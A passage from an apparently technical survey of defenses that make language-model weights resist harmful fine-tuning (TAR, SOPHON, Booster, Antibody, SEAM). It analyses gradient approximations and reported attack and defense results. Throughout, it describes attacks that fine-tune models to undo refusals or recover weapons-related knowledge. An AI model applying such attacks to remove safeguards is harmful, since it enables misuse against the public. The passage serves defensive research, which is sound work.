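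4. Back at the original weights, the defender computes the gradient of a second loss on harmless text. It combines the usual language-modeling loss with a penalty for activations that drift away from those of the initially safeguarded model.
5. The defender steps against a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weight 4 on resistance and 1 on usefulness.

The running total saves both time and memory. In principle each outer update should sample several independent attacks, but TAR runs one attack and treats points along it as the ends of shorter attacks. With 64 steps and a gradient every fourth step, one run gives attacks of 16 different lengths. In a small model the defender could average the 16 losses and backpropagate once, but that requires holding the intermediate results of 16 forward passes in memory at once. Adding each gradient to the total as soon as it is computed avoids this.

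If the defender samples the points $t_1, \dots, t_M$, the estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{TAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_{t_m}).$$

Each term is the first-order estimate for an attack that stops at step $t_m$, so the sum estimates the gradient of a loss averaged over the attack, as in MLAC. In the two-coordinate example, averaging over all ten steps still gives an estimate of $-(1,1)$, but the target is now the gradient of the averaged loss, which is exactly $-(0.100, 0.947)$. Measured against this new target, the relative error falls from 1.11 to 0.95 and the cosine similarity rises to 0.78, because fewer factors have compounded at the early points.

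The choice of defender's loss mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first used the negative of the attacker's loss, cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the next word of the training text. The model learned to make cross-entropy explode in the first few attack steps, but it stayed low at later steps. They then rewarded high entropy, meaning probability spread evenly over possible next words, and eventually the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in the run. To protect refusals, they used a third loss, direct preference optimization, which falls as the model learns to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer.

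### What the ablation isolates

To test the adversarial phase, Tamirisa and colleagues left it out and attacked the model with only the initial safeguard. They measured harmful accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. Averaged over the attacks, accuracy was 70.5 percent for the undefended model, 61.6 percent without the adversarial phase and 35.2 percent with it. An earlier version of the paper gives 59.4 and 31.3 percent for the last two, but in both versions the adversarial phase lowers accuracy by more than 25 points.

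That is good evidence that the phase helps against these attacks, but not that its gradient is accurate, because removing the phase also removes the simulated attack, the entropy loss and 750 updates of training. A separate baseline that maximizes entropy on hazardous text at the *unattacked* weights had a harmful accuracy of 65.8 percent after the attacks. A similar loss therefore achieves much less without a simulated attack, although this baseline also lacks Random Mapping and TAR's activation penalty. To isolate the effect of the gradient's accuracy, Tamirisa and colleagues would have needed to compare TAR with a version that used the same attacks and losses but a better estimate of the Jacobian, which they did not do.

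Making the model resistant also lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions, from 67.3 to 54.7 percent in the biosecurity experiment. In the earlier version, raising the weight on the resistance gradient from 1 to 4 cut harmful accuracy after attacks from 40.8 to 31.3 percent, but it also cut general-knowledge accuracy from 62.5 to 54.9 percent. Any defense may face such a tradeoff. The two-coordinate example with a penalty suggests that first-order estimates could make the tradeoff worse than necessary by changing model weights in directions that the attack will undo anyway. It is unknown how much of TAR's loss in general-knowledge accuracy comes from this.

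### SOPHON

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same estimate to protect image classifiers and diffusion models. The simulated attacker runs Adam for $K = 50$ steps, with a learning rate drawn from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and a batch size from 50 to 250. SOPHON sums the defender's losses measured after each step. The gradient of this sum involves second-order terms, which Deng and colleagues say they drop to reduce computation. The defense alternates between one update against the simulated attack and one ordinary training update on the original task, for 800 rounds.

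They also replaced the attacker's loss with one better suited to the defender. When a classifier assigns probability $\hat y$ to the correct class, the cross-entropy gradient grows as $\hat y$ falls, so a defender who maximizes cross-entropy takes larger and larger steps and training diverges. Their inverse cross-entropy, $-\log(1-\hat y)$, is a loss that the defender minimizes instead, and its gradient shrinks to zero with $\hat y$. A loss like this also limits the damage from a poor Jacobian. The error of the first-order estimate is

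$$\hat g - g = \left(I - \left(\frac{\partial z_K}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\right)\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K),$$

so for a given Jacobian, both the estimate and its error fade out as the defender's gradient goes to zero. The *relative* error need not improve, but the updates stop doing harm once the defender's loss is satisfied.

In the main classification experiment, Deng and colleagues started with a model that recognized ten easy categories of photographs and wanted to keep it from learning CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 steps, a hundred times as long as the simulated attack. The original model reached 84.8 percent accuracy and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7 percent, but the SOPHON model reached at most 15.2 percent, where guessing gives 10 percent. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6 to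 96.2 percent. They also wanted to keep a diffusion model from generating faces. After the same number of passes through the data, the SOPHON model's loss was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

These effects are large for a gradient that ignores curvature, and they show that first-order estimates can be useful for defense. They don't carry over easily to language models. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they never got a usable model despite heavy tuning. In the biosecurity experiment, the model's general-knowledge accuracy was 27.2 percent before any attack, barely above chance.

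### Half the pressure on the attacker's gradient

The bias is easiest to see for a defender who simply maximizes the attacker's loss after one step. Let $p = \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta)$ be the attacker's gradient at the original weights and $H$ the Hessian there. The attack moves the weights to $\theta - \eta p$, where the attacker's gradient is $p - \eta H p$ to first order in $\eta$. The defender wants to step *along* the gradient of $L_{\text{atk}}(\theta - \eta p)$, which is

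$$(I - \eta H)(p - \eta H p) = p - 2\eta H p + O(\eta^2).$$

The first-order estimate drops the factor $(I - \eta H)$ and leaves

$$p - \eta H p + O(\eta^2).$$

Stepping along $p$ raises the harmful loss at the original weights. Stepping along $-Hp$ shrinks the attacker's gradient, since $2Hp$ is the gradient of $\lVert p\rVert^2$, so the attacker's first step lowers the harmful loss by less. The estimate keeps all of the $p$ term but only half of the $-Hp$ term. It keeps that half because the defender measures the gradient after the attack has moved the weights; the other half would have come from the Jacobian.

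Nichol and colleagues extend the expansion to $K$ steps, with a different minibatch at each step and another for the outer loss. The coefficient of the curvature term is then $2K\eta$ in the exact gradient and $K\eta$ in the first-order estimate, so the estimate still omits half of the term. With separate minibatches, the term is also the gradient of the dot product between attack gradients from different batches. In ordinary meta-learning, the update makes these gradients more aligned, so that training on one batch helps with another. A defender's update has the opposite sign and makes them less aligned, so that training on some harmful examples helps the attacker less with others. A defender would seem to want this effect, and the first-order estimate weakens it.

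The expansion is accurate only when $\eta\lambda K$ is small, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. In the two-coordinate example, if the defender maximizes the attacker's loss after ten steps, the exact gradient keeps a fraction $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$ of the second component of $p$, and the estimate keeps $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. The expansion gives similar values, 0.8 and 0.9. For the first coordinate, $\eta\lambda K$ is 5, so the expansion does not apply.

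Even so, the estimate is accurate here, with a relative error of 0.12 and a cosine similarity above 0.99. The exact gradient is about $(0.000005, 0.0818)$ and the estimate is $(0.0049, 0.0904)$. The attack and its curvature are the same as before, when the defender's loss was $-z_1 - z_2$ and the relative error was 1.11. Only the vector that the missing Jacobian would multiply has changed. After ten steps the attacker has nearly finished minimizing the loss along the first coordinate, so the gradient of that same loss is already close to zero there. Omitting the Jacobian, which would shrink that component further, therefore adds little error. This does not help a defender who uses a different loss.

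So the first-order estimate is more accurate for the loss that Tamirisa and colleagues abandoned, at least in this example. With that loss, they found that the model raised the harmful loss at the start without slowing later progress. The estimate's bias might have contributed to this failure, because the estimate fully preserves the pressure to raise the initial loss. The failure might equally have come from the tendency of a maximized cross-entropy to diverge. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment with exact gradients.

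Nichol and colleagues found that the estimate works less well when the outer batch overlaps with data the inner loop has used. They compared drawing the outer batch from separate data with drawing it from the same pool. When the batches came from a shared pool in rotation, first-order MAML did well for up to four inner steps and got worse at five, when the last batch began to overlap with the earlier ones. They suggest that the gradient on examples the model has just trained on contains little useful information. TAR follows their advice by reserving a fifth of each hazardous dataset for the defender's loss.

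### Reversed and amplified changes

For a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the correct factor for scaling the gradient after $K$ attack steps with learning rate $\eta$ is $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$. The first-order estimate always uses 1. When $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the estimate has the right sign but is too large. Outside that range, it can be too small or have the wrong sign.

If $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative after an odd number of steps, so the estimate has the wrong sign. In the two-coordinate example, raising the attacker's learning rate to 0.38 makes the first coordinate's factor $-0.9$ per step. The exact meta-gradient is then $-(0.349, 0.679)$ for a ten-step attack and $(0.387, -0.706)$ for a nine-step attack, but the estimate is $-(1,1)$ for both. Increasing the first coordinate before the nine-step attack makes that coordinate end lower.

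At a learning rate of 0.38, the second coordinate still outweighs the error in the first, so a small step against the estimate lowers the post-attack loss. At 0.398, just below the learning rate at which the attack stops converging, the exact nine-step gradient is $(0.914, -0.694)$, and a small step against the estimate raises the loss. Averaging over many points along the attack, as TAR and SOPHON do, should reduce this problem because the sign alternates from one step to the next.

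Negative curvature makes the first-order estimate too small. Suppose the second coordinate's curvature is $-1$ instead of $0.1$, with the learning rate back at 0.1. Each step then multiplies a change by 1.1, so ten steps multiply it by 2.6 and a hundred steps by nearly 14,000. In such directions, the original weights sit near a ridge of the attack loss, and a small push before the attack determines which way the attack moves the model. A defender would like to find these directions because the attacker's own training would amplify a small change. The first-order estimate gives them no more weight than directions in which the attack doesn't amplify a change at all. The exact gradient does give them more weight, but it can explode over a long attack.

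### When the estimate would be exact

There is a setting in which ignoring the attack's response is correct. Suppose the attacker can add any displacement $d$ from a fixed set $D$ and picks the one that is worst for the defender:

$$V(\theta) = \max_{d \in D} L_{\text{def}}(\theta + d).$$

If $D$ is closed and bounded, $L_{\text{def}}$ has a continuous gradient and the worst displacement $d^*$ is unique, then Danskin's theorem, a form of the envelope theorem from economics, gives

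$$\nabla V(\theta) = \nabla L_{\text{def}}(\theta + d^*).$$

The first-order estimate treats the worst displacement $d^*$ as fixed when differentiating the loss with respect to $\theta$. Changing $\theta$ does change $d^*$, but at a maximum, a small permitted shift in $d$ has no first-order effect on the loss. Adversarial training against altered inputs relies on the same argument. A simulated fine-tuning attack violates the argument's premises in several ways.

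The attacker would have to maximize the defender's loss. TAR's attacker minimizes cross-entropy while its defender rewards entropy or a preference for refusals, so their objectives aren't opposites. SOPHON's inverse cross-entropy comes closer. On a single example, anything that lowers the attacker's cross-entropy raises the defender's loss, but the weights that minimize the attacker's average loss over a dataset may not maximize the defender's. When the objectives differ, a longer attack doesn't fix the mismatch. After 1,000 steps of the two-coordinate attack with the defender's loss $-z_1 - z_2$, the exact meta-gradient has almost vanished, but the estimate is still $-(1,1)$, a relative error of over 30,000. A defender who followed the estimate would keep giving up usefulness for protection that the attack erases almost completely.

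The theorem also applies only once the attack has finished. If the defender uses the negative of the attacker's loss, the error for ten steps is only 0.12, as calculated above, but it grows before the theorem applies. After 100 steps the estimate points in the right direction but is 2.7 times too long. If the attack runs to convergence without any limit on the displacement, the exact gradient and the estimate both go to zero, so they agree but give the defender no information. The theorem is useful only when some limit stops the attacker short of the minimum.

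That limit would have to be independent of the original weights. With plain gradient descent, how far the attack moves the weights depends on the size of the gradients, which depends on $\theta$. Making those gradients small is one of the main ways to resist an attack, but Danskin's setting excludes this defense because the set $D$ is fixed. Adam comes closer to a fixed limit, since each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Over 64 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$, a weight in TAR's simulated attack can move by about 0.0013. But the attacker follows a single path through this region, with an endpoint that depends on the starting point, rather than searching the whole region for the weights that are worst for the defender.

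It is harder to judge whether the worst displacement is unique. If two displacements are equally bad for the defender, $V$ has a kink at $\theta$, and a step that helps against one may not help against the other. Sampling several attacks, as TAR does, is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't supply the missing Jacobian.

### The record in few-shot learning

The case for first-order estimates originally came from few-shot learning, where a model learns a new task from a handful of examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML and also tested a first-order version, which drops the second-order terms. On Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, accuracy with one example per class was 48.1 percent for the first-order version and 48.7 percent for the full one. With five examples per class, both reached about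 63.1 percent. The first-order version was about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation that their networks use ReLU units, which are linear except at a single point, so the second derivatives may be mostly close to zero.

The two methods' results sometimes differ. Nichol and colleagues report that on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, the full method scored 98.7 percent and the first-order version 98.3 percent when choosing among five characters after one example of each. With twenty characters, the scores were 95.8 and 89.4 percent. The first-order runs used hyperparameters chosen for the full method, so better tuning might have closed some of that gap.

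*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the missing second-order term as an extra error in the gradient and derives conditions under which this error does not affect convergence. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) cites that analysis when describing the bias of first-order MAML as irreducible.

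Reptile, a related shortcut introduced by Nichol and colleagues, moves the starting weights toward the trained ones and so gets some curvature information from the path between them. It has worked less well with more complicated inner loops. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) compared the signs of Reptile's approximation with those of the true second-order term in a reinforcement-learning problem with Adam in the inner loop, and found the approximation poor. A defender could not use Reptile unmodified anyway, because it has no separate outer loss.

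First-order estimates are likely to be less accurate for defenses than for few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, the inner and outer losses measure the same task, so the inner loop flattens the outer loss along the directions where omitting the Jacobian would cause the most error. A defense whose outer loss differs from the attacker's loss lacks this protection. The inner loops used in few-shot training are also short (five to ten steps in Nichol and colleagues' Reptile experiments), whereas an attacker may train for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the error compounds with each one.

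Tamirisa and colleagues point out that the goals also differ, because meta-learning is used to find starting weights close to the optimum for many tasks, while a defender wants weights far from the optimum for many attackers. Near an optimum the outer gradient is small, so even a large relative error moves the weights very little. A defender's outer gradient isn't small until the defensive loss levels off, so before then the same relative error moves the weights further.

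Distance from the attacker's optimum could make the first-order estimate more or less accurate. If the defense succeeds by placing the model on a broad plateau, where the harmful loss is high and nearly flat, the Hessians are small, the attack Jacobian is close to the identity, and the estimate becomes accurate. TAR aims for this kind of flatness. If the defense instead succeeds by making the attack loss sharply curved, so that ordinary learning rates overshoot, the estimate gets worse as the defense improves. Loss curves that stay flat during TAR's simulated attacks are consistent with a plateau, but the loss along one path gives little information about curvature in other directions, and Tamirisa and colleagues do not report the Hessian.

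## Curvature estimated from differences between gradients

First-order estimates leave out the attack's curvature, but a defender can recover some of it from two ordinary gradients. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, so the difference between the gradients at two nearby points approximates the Hessian times the displacement between them. For a vector $v$ and a small number $\epsilon$,

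$$H v \approx \frac{\nabla L(z + \epsilon v) - \nabla L(z)}{\epsilon}.$$

This is a finite-difference Hessian-vector product. It takes one extra gradient and no second differentiation. In the two-coordinate example, the attack gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(5, 0.1)$. With $v = (-1,-1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second gradient is $(4.95, 0.099)$. Subtracting the first gradient from the second and dividing by 0.01 gives $(-5, -0.1)$, the same product as differentiating twice. The answer is exact because the gradient of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate.

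A defender could use this formula for every product in the full backward pass, but would still need the weights from every attack step and an extra gradient for each step. The defenses in this section avoid this by simulating only one attack step or by comparing gradients at the original weights.

### Choosing the step size

When the loss isn't quadratic, the Hessian changes between the two points. If it changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance and $v$ has length 1, the approximation error is at most $\epsilon M/2$, so a small $\epsilon$ keeps this error small. But if $\epsilon$ is too small, the computer can round both gradients to the same values. With three significant digits and $\epsilon = 0.0004$, both gradients in the example round to $(5.00, 0.100)$, so the estimated curvature is zero.

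Suppose rounding changes each gradient, of length $G$, by a fraction $u$. The difference is then wrong by up to $2uG$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ magnifies this error. The total is at most about

$$\frac{\epsilon M}{2} + \frac{2uG}{\epsilon},$$

which is smallest at $\epsilon = 2\sqrt{uG/M}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{uGM}$. If $G = M = 1$, the best $\epsilon$ is about 0.0005 for ordinary 32-bit numbers. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, it is about 0.12, and the error there is also about 0.12. Real gradients accumulate rounding errors over many operations, so these figures are optimistic.

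Rounding affects the weights too. A displacement of length 0.001 spread evenly over 7 billion weights changes each by about $10^{-8}$. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about $10^{-4}$ apart, so rounding would erase the displacement.

Sampling noise can also distort the estimate. If the defender computes the two gradients on different minibatches, their difference mostly reflects the change in data rather than the curvature. The defender therefore has to compute both gradients with the same minibatch and the same random choices inside the network.

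### Booster's one-step penalty

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bases a defense on such a difference. It considers a company that fine-tunes its own model on data uploaded by customers, some of it harmful. The attacker controls the data but not the training, and so has less power than someone who has downloaded the weights.

Booster adds a penalty to ordinary safety training, which teaches refusals. Let $p = \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta)$ be the attacker's gradient and $u = p/\lVert p\rVert$ the vector of length 1 in the same direction. The penalty is the drop in harmful loss after one attack step of length $\alpha$:

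$$R(\theta) = L_{\text{atk}}(\theta) - L_{\text{atk}}(\theta - \alpha u).$$

The defender minimizes the refusal loss plus $\lambda R(\theta)$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the weight on the penalty. Booster estimates the penalty's gradient by

$$\hat r = \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta) - \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta - \alpha u),$$

with both gradients on the same harmful batch. Each update needs three gradients, counting the one for refusals.

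The subtraction removes the part of the first-order estimate that raises the harmful loss at the original weights, and leaves the part that shrinks the attacker's gradient. Huang and colleagues first tried maximizing cross-entropy after the attack step, but the loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt. Training was stable when they used the difference instead.

### Why the dropped term is small

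Booster's estimate ignores the fact that the direction $u$ changes with $\theta$. Let $U$ be the matrix of derivatives of $u$ with respect to $\theta$. The exact gradient is

$$\nabla R(\theta) = \hat r + \alpha\, U^\top \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta - \alpha u).$$

Huang and colleagues drop the second term by treating the derivative of the attack step as constant, as first-order MAML does. There is a better justification. Since $u$ always has length 1, it can turn but not stretch, so any small change in it is perpendicular to $u$. Differentiating $u \cdot u = 1$ gives $U^\top u = 0$. The attacker's gradient after the step is

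$$\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta - \alpha u) = \lVert p\rVert u - \alpha H u + O(\alpha^2).$$

Multiplying by $U^\top$ removes the first part, so the dropped term is $-\alpha^2 U^\top H u$ plus smaller terms. The estimate is $\alpha H u$ to leading order. Halving $\alpha$ therefore halves the estimate but quarters the error.

In the two-coordinate example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is $(0.49990, 0.00020)$ and the exact gradient is $(0.49988, 0.00022)$, so the relative gradient error is about 0.00006.

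This argument requires a normalized step. If the simulated attacker takes the plain step $\alpha p$, the drop in harmful loss is $\alpha\lVert p\rVert^2$ to leading order, and its gradient is $2\alpha Hp$. The difference between the two gradients is $\alpha Hp$, which is half the correct length. A one-step first-order estimate misses the same half, but here the direction is correct, so doubling $\lambda$ corrects the error. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the example gives an estimate of $(0.025, 0.00001)$ and an exact gradient of about $(0.050, 0.00002)$. With a larger step of 0.1, the first coordinate of the estimate is two-thirds of the correct value and the second is still about half, so no single rescaling is exact.

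The normalized estimate can also fail. To leading order, its relative error is at most $\alpha\lVert H\rVert/\lVert p\rVert$, where $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest curvature in absolute value. The penalty is approximately $\alpha\lVert p\rVert$, so successful training makes $\lVert p\rVert$ small. Unless the curvature also falls, the bound on the error grows as the defense improves.

### What Booster achieved

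Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts. They set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$ and trained only a low-rank set of added weights. They then fine-tuned the model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment-classification task. A moderation model flagged 8.3 percent of the answers to harmful prompts, compared with 33.7 percent for a model given ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the sentiment task was essentially unchanged, but safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

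Booster's protection weakened as the attack grew. When 20 percent of the data was harmful, 25.5 percent of answers were harmful with Booster and 61.7 percent with ordinary training. With 2,500 examples, 10 percent of them harmful as before, the figures were 50.9 and 75.3 percent.

The harmful share also depended on the step length $\alpha$. It was 31.8 percent at $\alpha = 0$, 4.7 percent at 0.01 and 8.3 percent at 0.1, but larger steps destabilized training or made the defense ineffective, with harmful shares as high as 78 percent. A large $\alpha$ makes the gradient estimate worse, but it also strengthens the penalty, which depends to leading order on the product $\lambda\alpha$. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$ also made the defense ineffective, with a harmful share of 77.2 percent. The step-length experiment therefore can't show how much of the failure came from gradient error.

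In the two-coordinate example, the attacker's gradient is smallest at the attacker's minimum, so a step that reduces Booster's penalty has the side effect of moving the weights toward that minimum. In a real model, the refusal loss counteracts this, but not completely. Over 10,000 updates, the loss on harmful answers rose from 1.58 to 3.92 with ordinary safety training, but only to 1.74 with Booster. The attacker therefore starts closer to its goal with Booster, although the smaller gradient slows its progress.

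### Antibody

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, describe the same penalty as a measure of sharpness, the most that the harmful loss can fall within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{atk}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert d\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{atk}}(\theta + d).$$

Here the displacement comes from a fixed set, so Danskin's theorem applies. If the best displacement $d^*$ is unique, the exact gradient is $\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta) - \nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta + d^*)$. Antibody approximates $d^*$ with one normalized gradient step, which gives the same difference between gradients that Booster uses.

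One addition is a weight on the penalty that adapts to each update. Let $s$ be the gradient of the sharpness and $\nabla L_{\text{align}}$ the gradient of the refusal loss. Antibody requires each update to reduce the sharpness at a minimum rate and otherwise stay as close as possible to $\nabla L_{\text{align}}$. With the minimum rate that Nguyen and colleagues suggest, the weight is

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\ \xi - \frac{s \cdot \nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\right),$$

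where $\xi$ is the step size. If refusal training already makes the harmful loss flat enough, the weight is zero. If refusal training makes the harmful loss sharper, the weight grows to cancel the conflict. A constant weight gives Booster.

Antibody also trains the model to refuse after the simulated step, without differentiating through that step. The perpendicularity argument does not cover this refusal term. If $q$ is the gradient of the refusal loss, the omitted part is approximately $-\alpha U^\top q$, where $\alpha$ is the step length. It is proportional to $\alpha$ rather than $\alpha^2$ because $q$ need not point along $u$. For a short step, the omitted part is small compared with $q$, but it is of the same order in $\alpha$ as the curvature effect that the estimate keeps.

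During the customer's fine-tuning, the last addition gives an example less weight when the model assigns a higher probability to a generic refusal than to the answer in the training data. Only a company that runs the fine-tuning can do this, because someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 20 percent of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 1.24 percent with Antibody, 9.06 percent with Booster and 23.94 percent with ordinary training. Nguyen and colleagues then added Antibody's components one at a time. The adaptive sharpness penalty alone gave 13.02 percent, worse than Booster's constant weight. Reweighting the examples lowered the score to 4.44 percent, and refusal training after the simulated step lowered it to 1.24 percent. Much of the improvement depends on control of the fine-tuning run, so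 Antibody's overall score is little evidence that it would protect open weights.

### A hybrid with perturbed embeddings

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Booster with Vaccine, an earlier defense that trains the model to keep refusing when its internal activations shift in the most damaging direction. The combined method, VaccineBooster, adds Booster's gradient difference to a refusal gradient computed with shifted activations. Each update needs about four gradients. Huang and colleagues had already tested a very similar combination, using less safety data than usual. The average harmful score in their test was 41.2 percent for the combination, 45.1 percent for Booster alone and 62.1 percent for Vaccine alone.

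Akram and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 500 examples, all harmful. On OpenAI's moderation score, where lower is safer, the hybrid scored 0.315, Booster alone 0.401 and Vaccine alone 0.411. But the hybrid refused only 20 percent of harmful prompts after the attack, compared with 50 percent for Booster and 30 percent for Vaccine. They suggest a tradeoff between safe content and explicit refusals, but caution that they used ten prompts and one run per configuration. A second run of the same hybrid refused 40 percent. They had no undefended model for comparison.

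They also set the penalty weight to $\lambda = 0.001$, with $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes the penalty 5,000 times weaker than Booster's default. The added term can be at most about 0.2 percent as long as the harmful gradient. When Huang and colleagues tried $\lambda = 0.1$, a hundred times larger, the harmful score fell only to 25.6 percent. The model labeled Booster alone may therefore have been close to one with ordinary safety training.

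Rounding could have weakened the penalty further, because the implementation runs in bfloat16. With about 25 million trained weights, a simulated step of length 0.1 changes a typical weight by about 0.00002, but neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 0.01 are 0.00006 apart. If the trained weights were also in bfloat16, rounding would have erased much of the simulated step.

### SEAM and the cosine between gradients

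*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a defense designed to make a successful attack ruin the model. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary data. SEAM minimizes their cosine similarity $c$. If they point in opposite directions, each step that teaches harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attack needs more steps, and trains the model to refuse harmful prompts.

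Write $\bar g_a$ and $\bar g_b$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $H_a$ and $H_b$ for the Hessians of the two losses. The gradient of the cosine is

$$\nabla c = \frac{H_a(\bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a)}{\lVert g_a\rVert} + \frac{H_b(\bar g_a - c\,\bar g_b)}{\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

The vector $\bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a$ is the part of $\bar g_b$ perpendicular to $\bar g_a$, because only turning a gradient, not stretching it, can change the cosine. SEAM replaces each Hessian-vector product with a difference:

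$$\widehat{\nabla c} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{g_a(\theta + \epsilon(\bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a)) - g_a(\theta)}{\lVert g_a\rVert} + \frac{g_b(\theta + \epsilon(\bar g_a - c\,\bar g_b)) - g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\right).$$

That takes four gradients. If the two Hessians change by at most $M_a$ and $M_b$ per unit of distance near $\theta$, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \widehat{\nabla c} - \nabla c\rVert \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_a}{\lVert g_a\rVert} + \frac{M_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\right) + O(\epsilon^2).$$

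The bound covers only the approximation error, not rounding. The proof also yields a factor of $1 - c^2$, which the final bound omits. This factor means that the approximation error shrinks as the gradients approach opposite directions. Rounding error does not shrink in the same way, so it matters more late in training.

Wang and colleagues tested how the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ affects the defense on Llama-2-7B. They trained with the cosine loss alone and attacked at learning rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. A radius of $10^{-6}$, or of $10^{-2}$ and above, either damaged the model before any attack or made it collapse less afterward. They chose $10^{-3}$. The failure at $10^{-6}$ fits the rounding argument, because a displacement of that length, spread evenly over 7 billion weights, would change each weight by about $10^{-11}$, less than the gap between neighboring 32-bit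 numbers near 0.02.

This test comes closer than Booster's to isolating gradient error. Booster's step length $\alpha$ is part of the loss it minimizes, whereas SEAM's $\epsilon$ affects only the gradient estimate. The worse results are therefore evidence that a poor estimate can weaken a defense. But the test shows only that very bad choices of $\epsilon$ do this, not how much error a defense can tolerate, because Wang and colleagues did not measure the gradient error at each $\epsilon$.

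They tested the full method by fine-tuning all the weights on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, repeating each attack 20 times. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the average harmfulness score was 3.1 percent for SEAM and 77.5 percent for the undefended model. At $2\times10^{-4}$, SEAM's score was zero, but its average accuracy on general benchmarks had fallen from 50.9 to 26.6 percent, and its answers were strings of disconnected words. Without the cosine loss, the attacks left general accuracy largely intact, so the estimated gradient appears to produce the intended collapse.

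Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while general accuracy stays above 30 percent. None of their attacks on Llama-2-7B met this criterion in the main comparison, but some attacks on other models did. A Llama model with 3 billion weights reached 17.5 percent harmfulness with 40.4 percent accuracy, and one with 8 billion reached 12.6 percent with 35.5 percent accuracy. Both harmfulness scores are far below those of the undefended versions, which were about 78 percent.

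### An accurate gradient for a one-step objective

Booster's estimate can be nearly exact for the loss it targets, but that loss describes only the first step of an attack. Directions in which the harmful loss has little curvature barely affect the first step, yet a long attack can exploit them.

In the two-coordinate example, with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the exact gradient of the drop in attack loss is about $(3.75, 0.002)$ after one step and about $(5, 0.1)$ after 500 steps. The second component is 50 times larger for the long attack, while the first is only a third larger. Even a perfect estimate of the one-step gradient would therefore give the slow direction far too little weight.

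Huang and colleagues' test with more examples supports the same conclusion, but it increased the number of harmful examples along with the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and fine-tuned for longer. Booster's harmful score rose substantially between 10 and 100 passes over the data, and it also rose quickly with the learning rate. A more accurate gradient of the same one-step penalty might not have helped, though nobody has measured the error of Booster's estimate on a language model.

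SEAM compares gradients only at the original weights and simulates no attack steps, yet its models collapsed during 250-step attacks. Training for opposing gradients evidently changed the loss over a wider region than the objective covers. The theory behind the gradient estimate does not guarantee such a wide effect, because its error bound applies only within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original weights.

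## Shorter attacks and shorter backward passes

A one-step simulated attack gives too little weight to the slow directions that a long attack exploits, but backpropagating through hundreds of steps takes a lot of computation. A defender can reduce the computation by simulating a shorter attack and backpropagating through all of it, or by simulating a full-length attack and backpropagating through only the last steps.

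Researchers use "truncation" both for shortening the attack, which changes the objective, and for shortening the backward pass, which keeps the objective but approximates its gradient. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), which attacks classifiers that run a short optimization on every input, mixes the two terms. One of its methods, Truncated Modulation Optimization, is based on the principle of truncated backpropagation, but it runs only some of the optimization steps and backpropagates through all the steps it runs. The paper warns that an altered input that fools the classifier after the shortened run may not fool it after the full one.

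In the two-coordinate example, suppose the defender only needs the second coordinate to be at least 0.92 after the ten-step attack, and uses the loss $\max(0,\ 0.92 - z_2)$. After five steps the coordinate is 0.951, so the loss is zero and a five-step simulated attack gives a gradient of zero. After ten steps the coordinate is 0.904, so the defense has failed, and the exact meta-gradient is $-(0, 0.904)$. A defender who simulates all ten steps can approximate this gradient without differentiating through all of them.

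### Truncated backpropagation and its error bound

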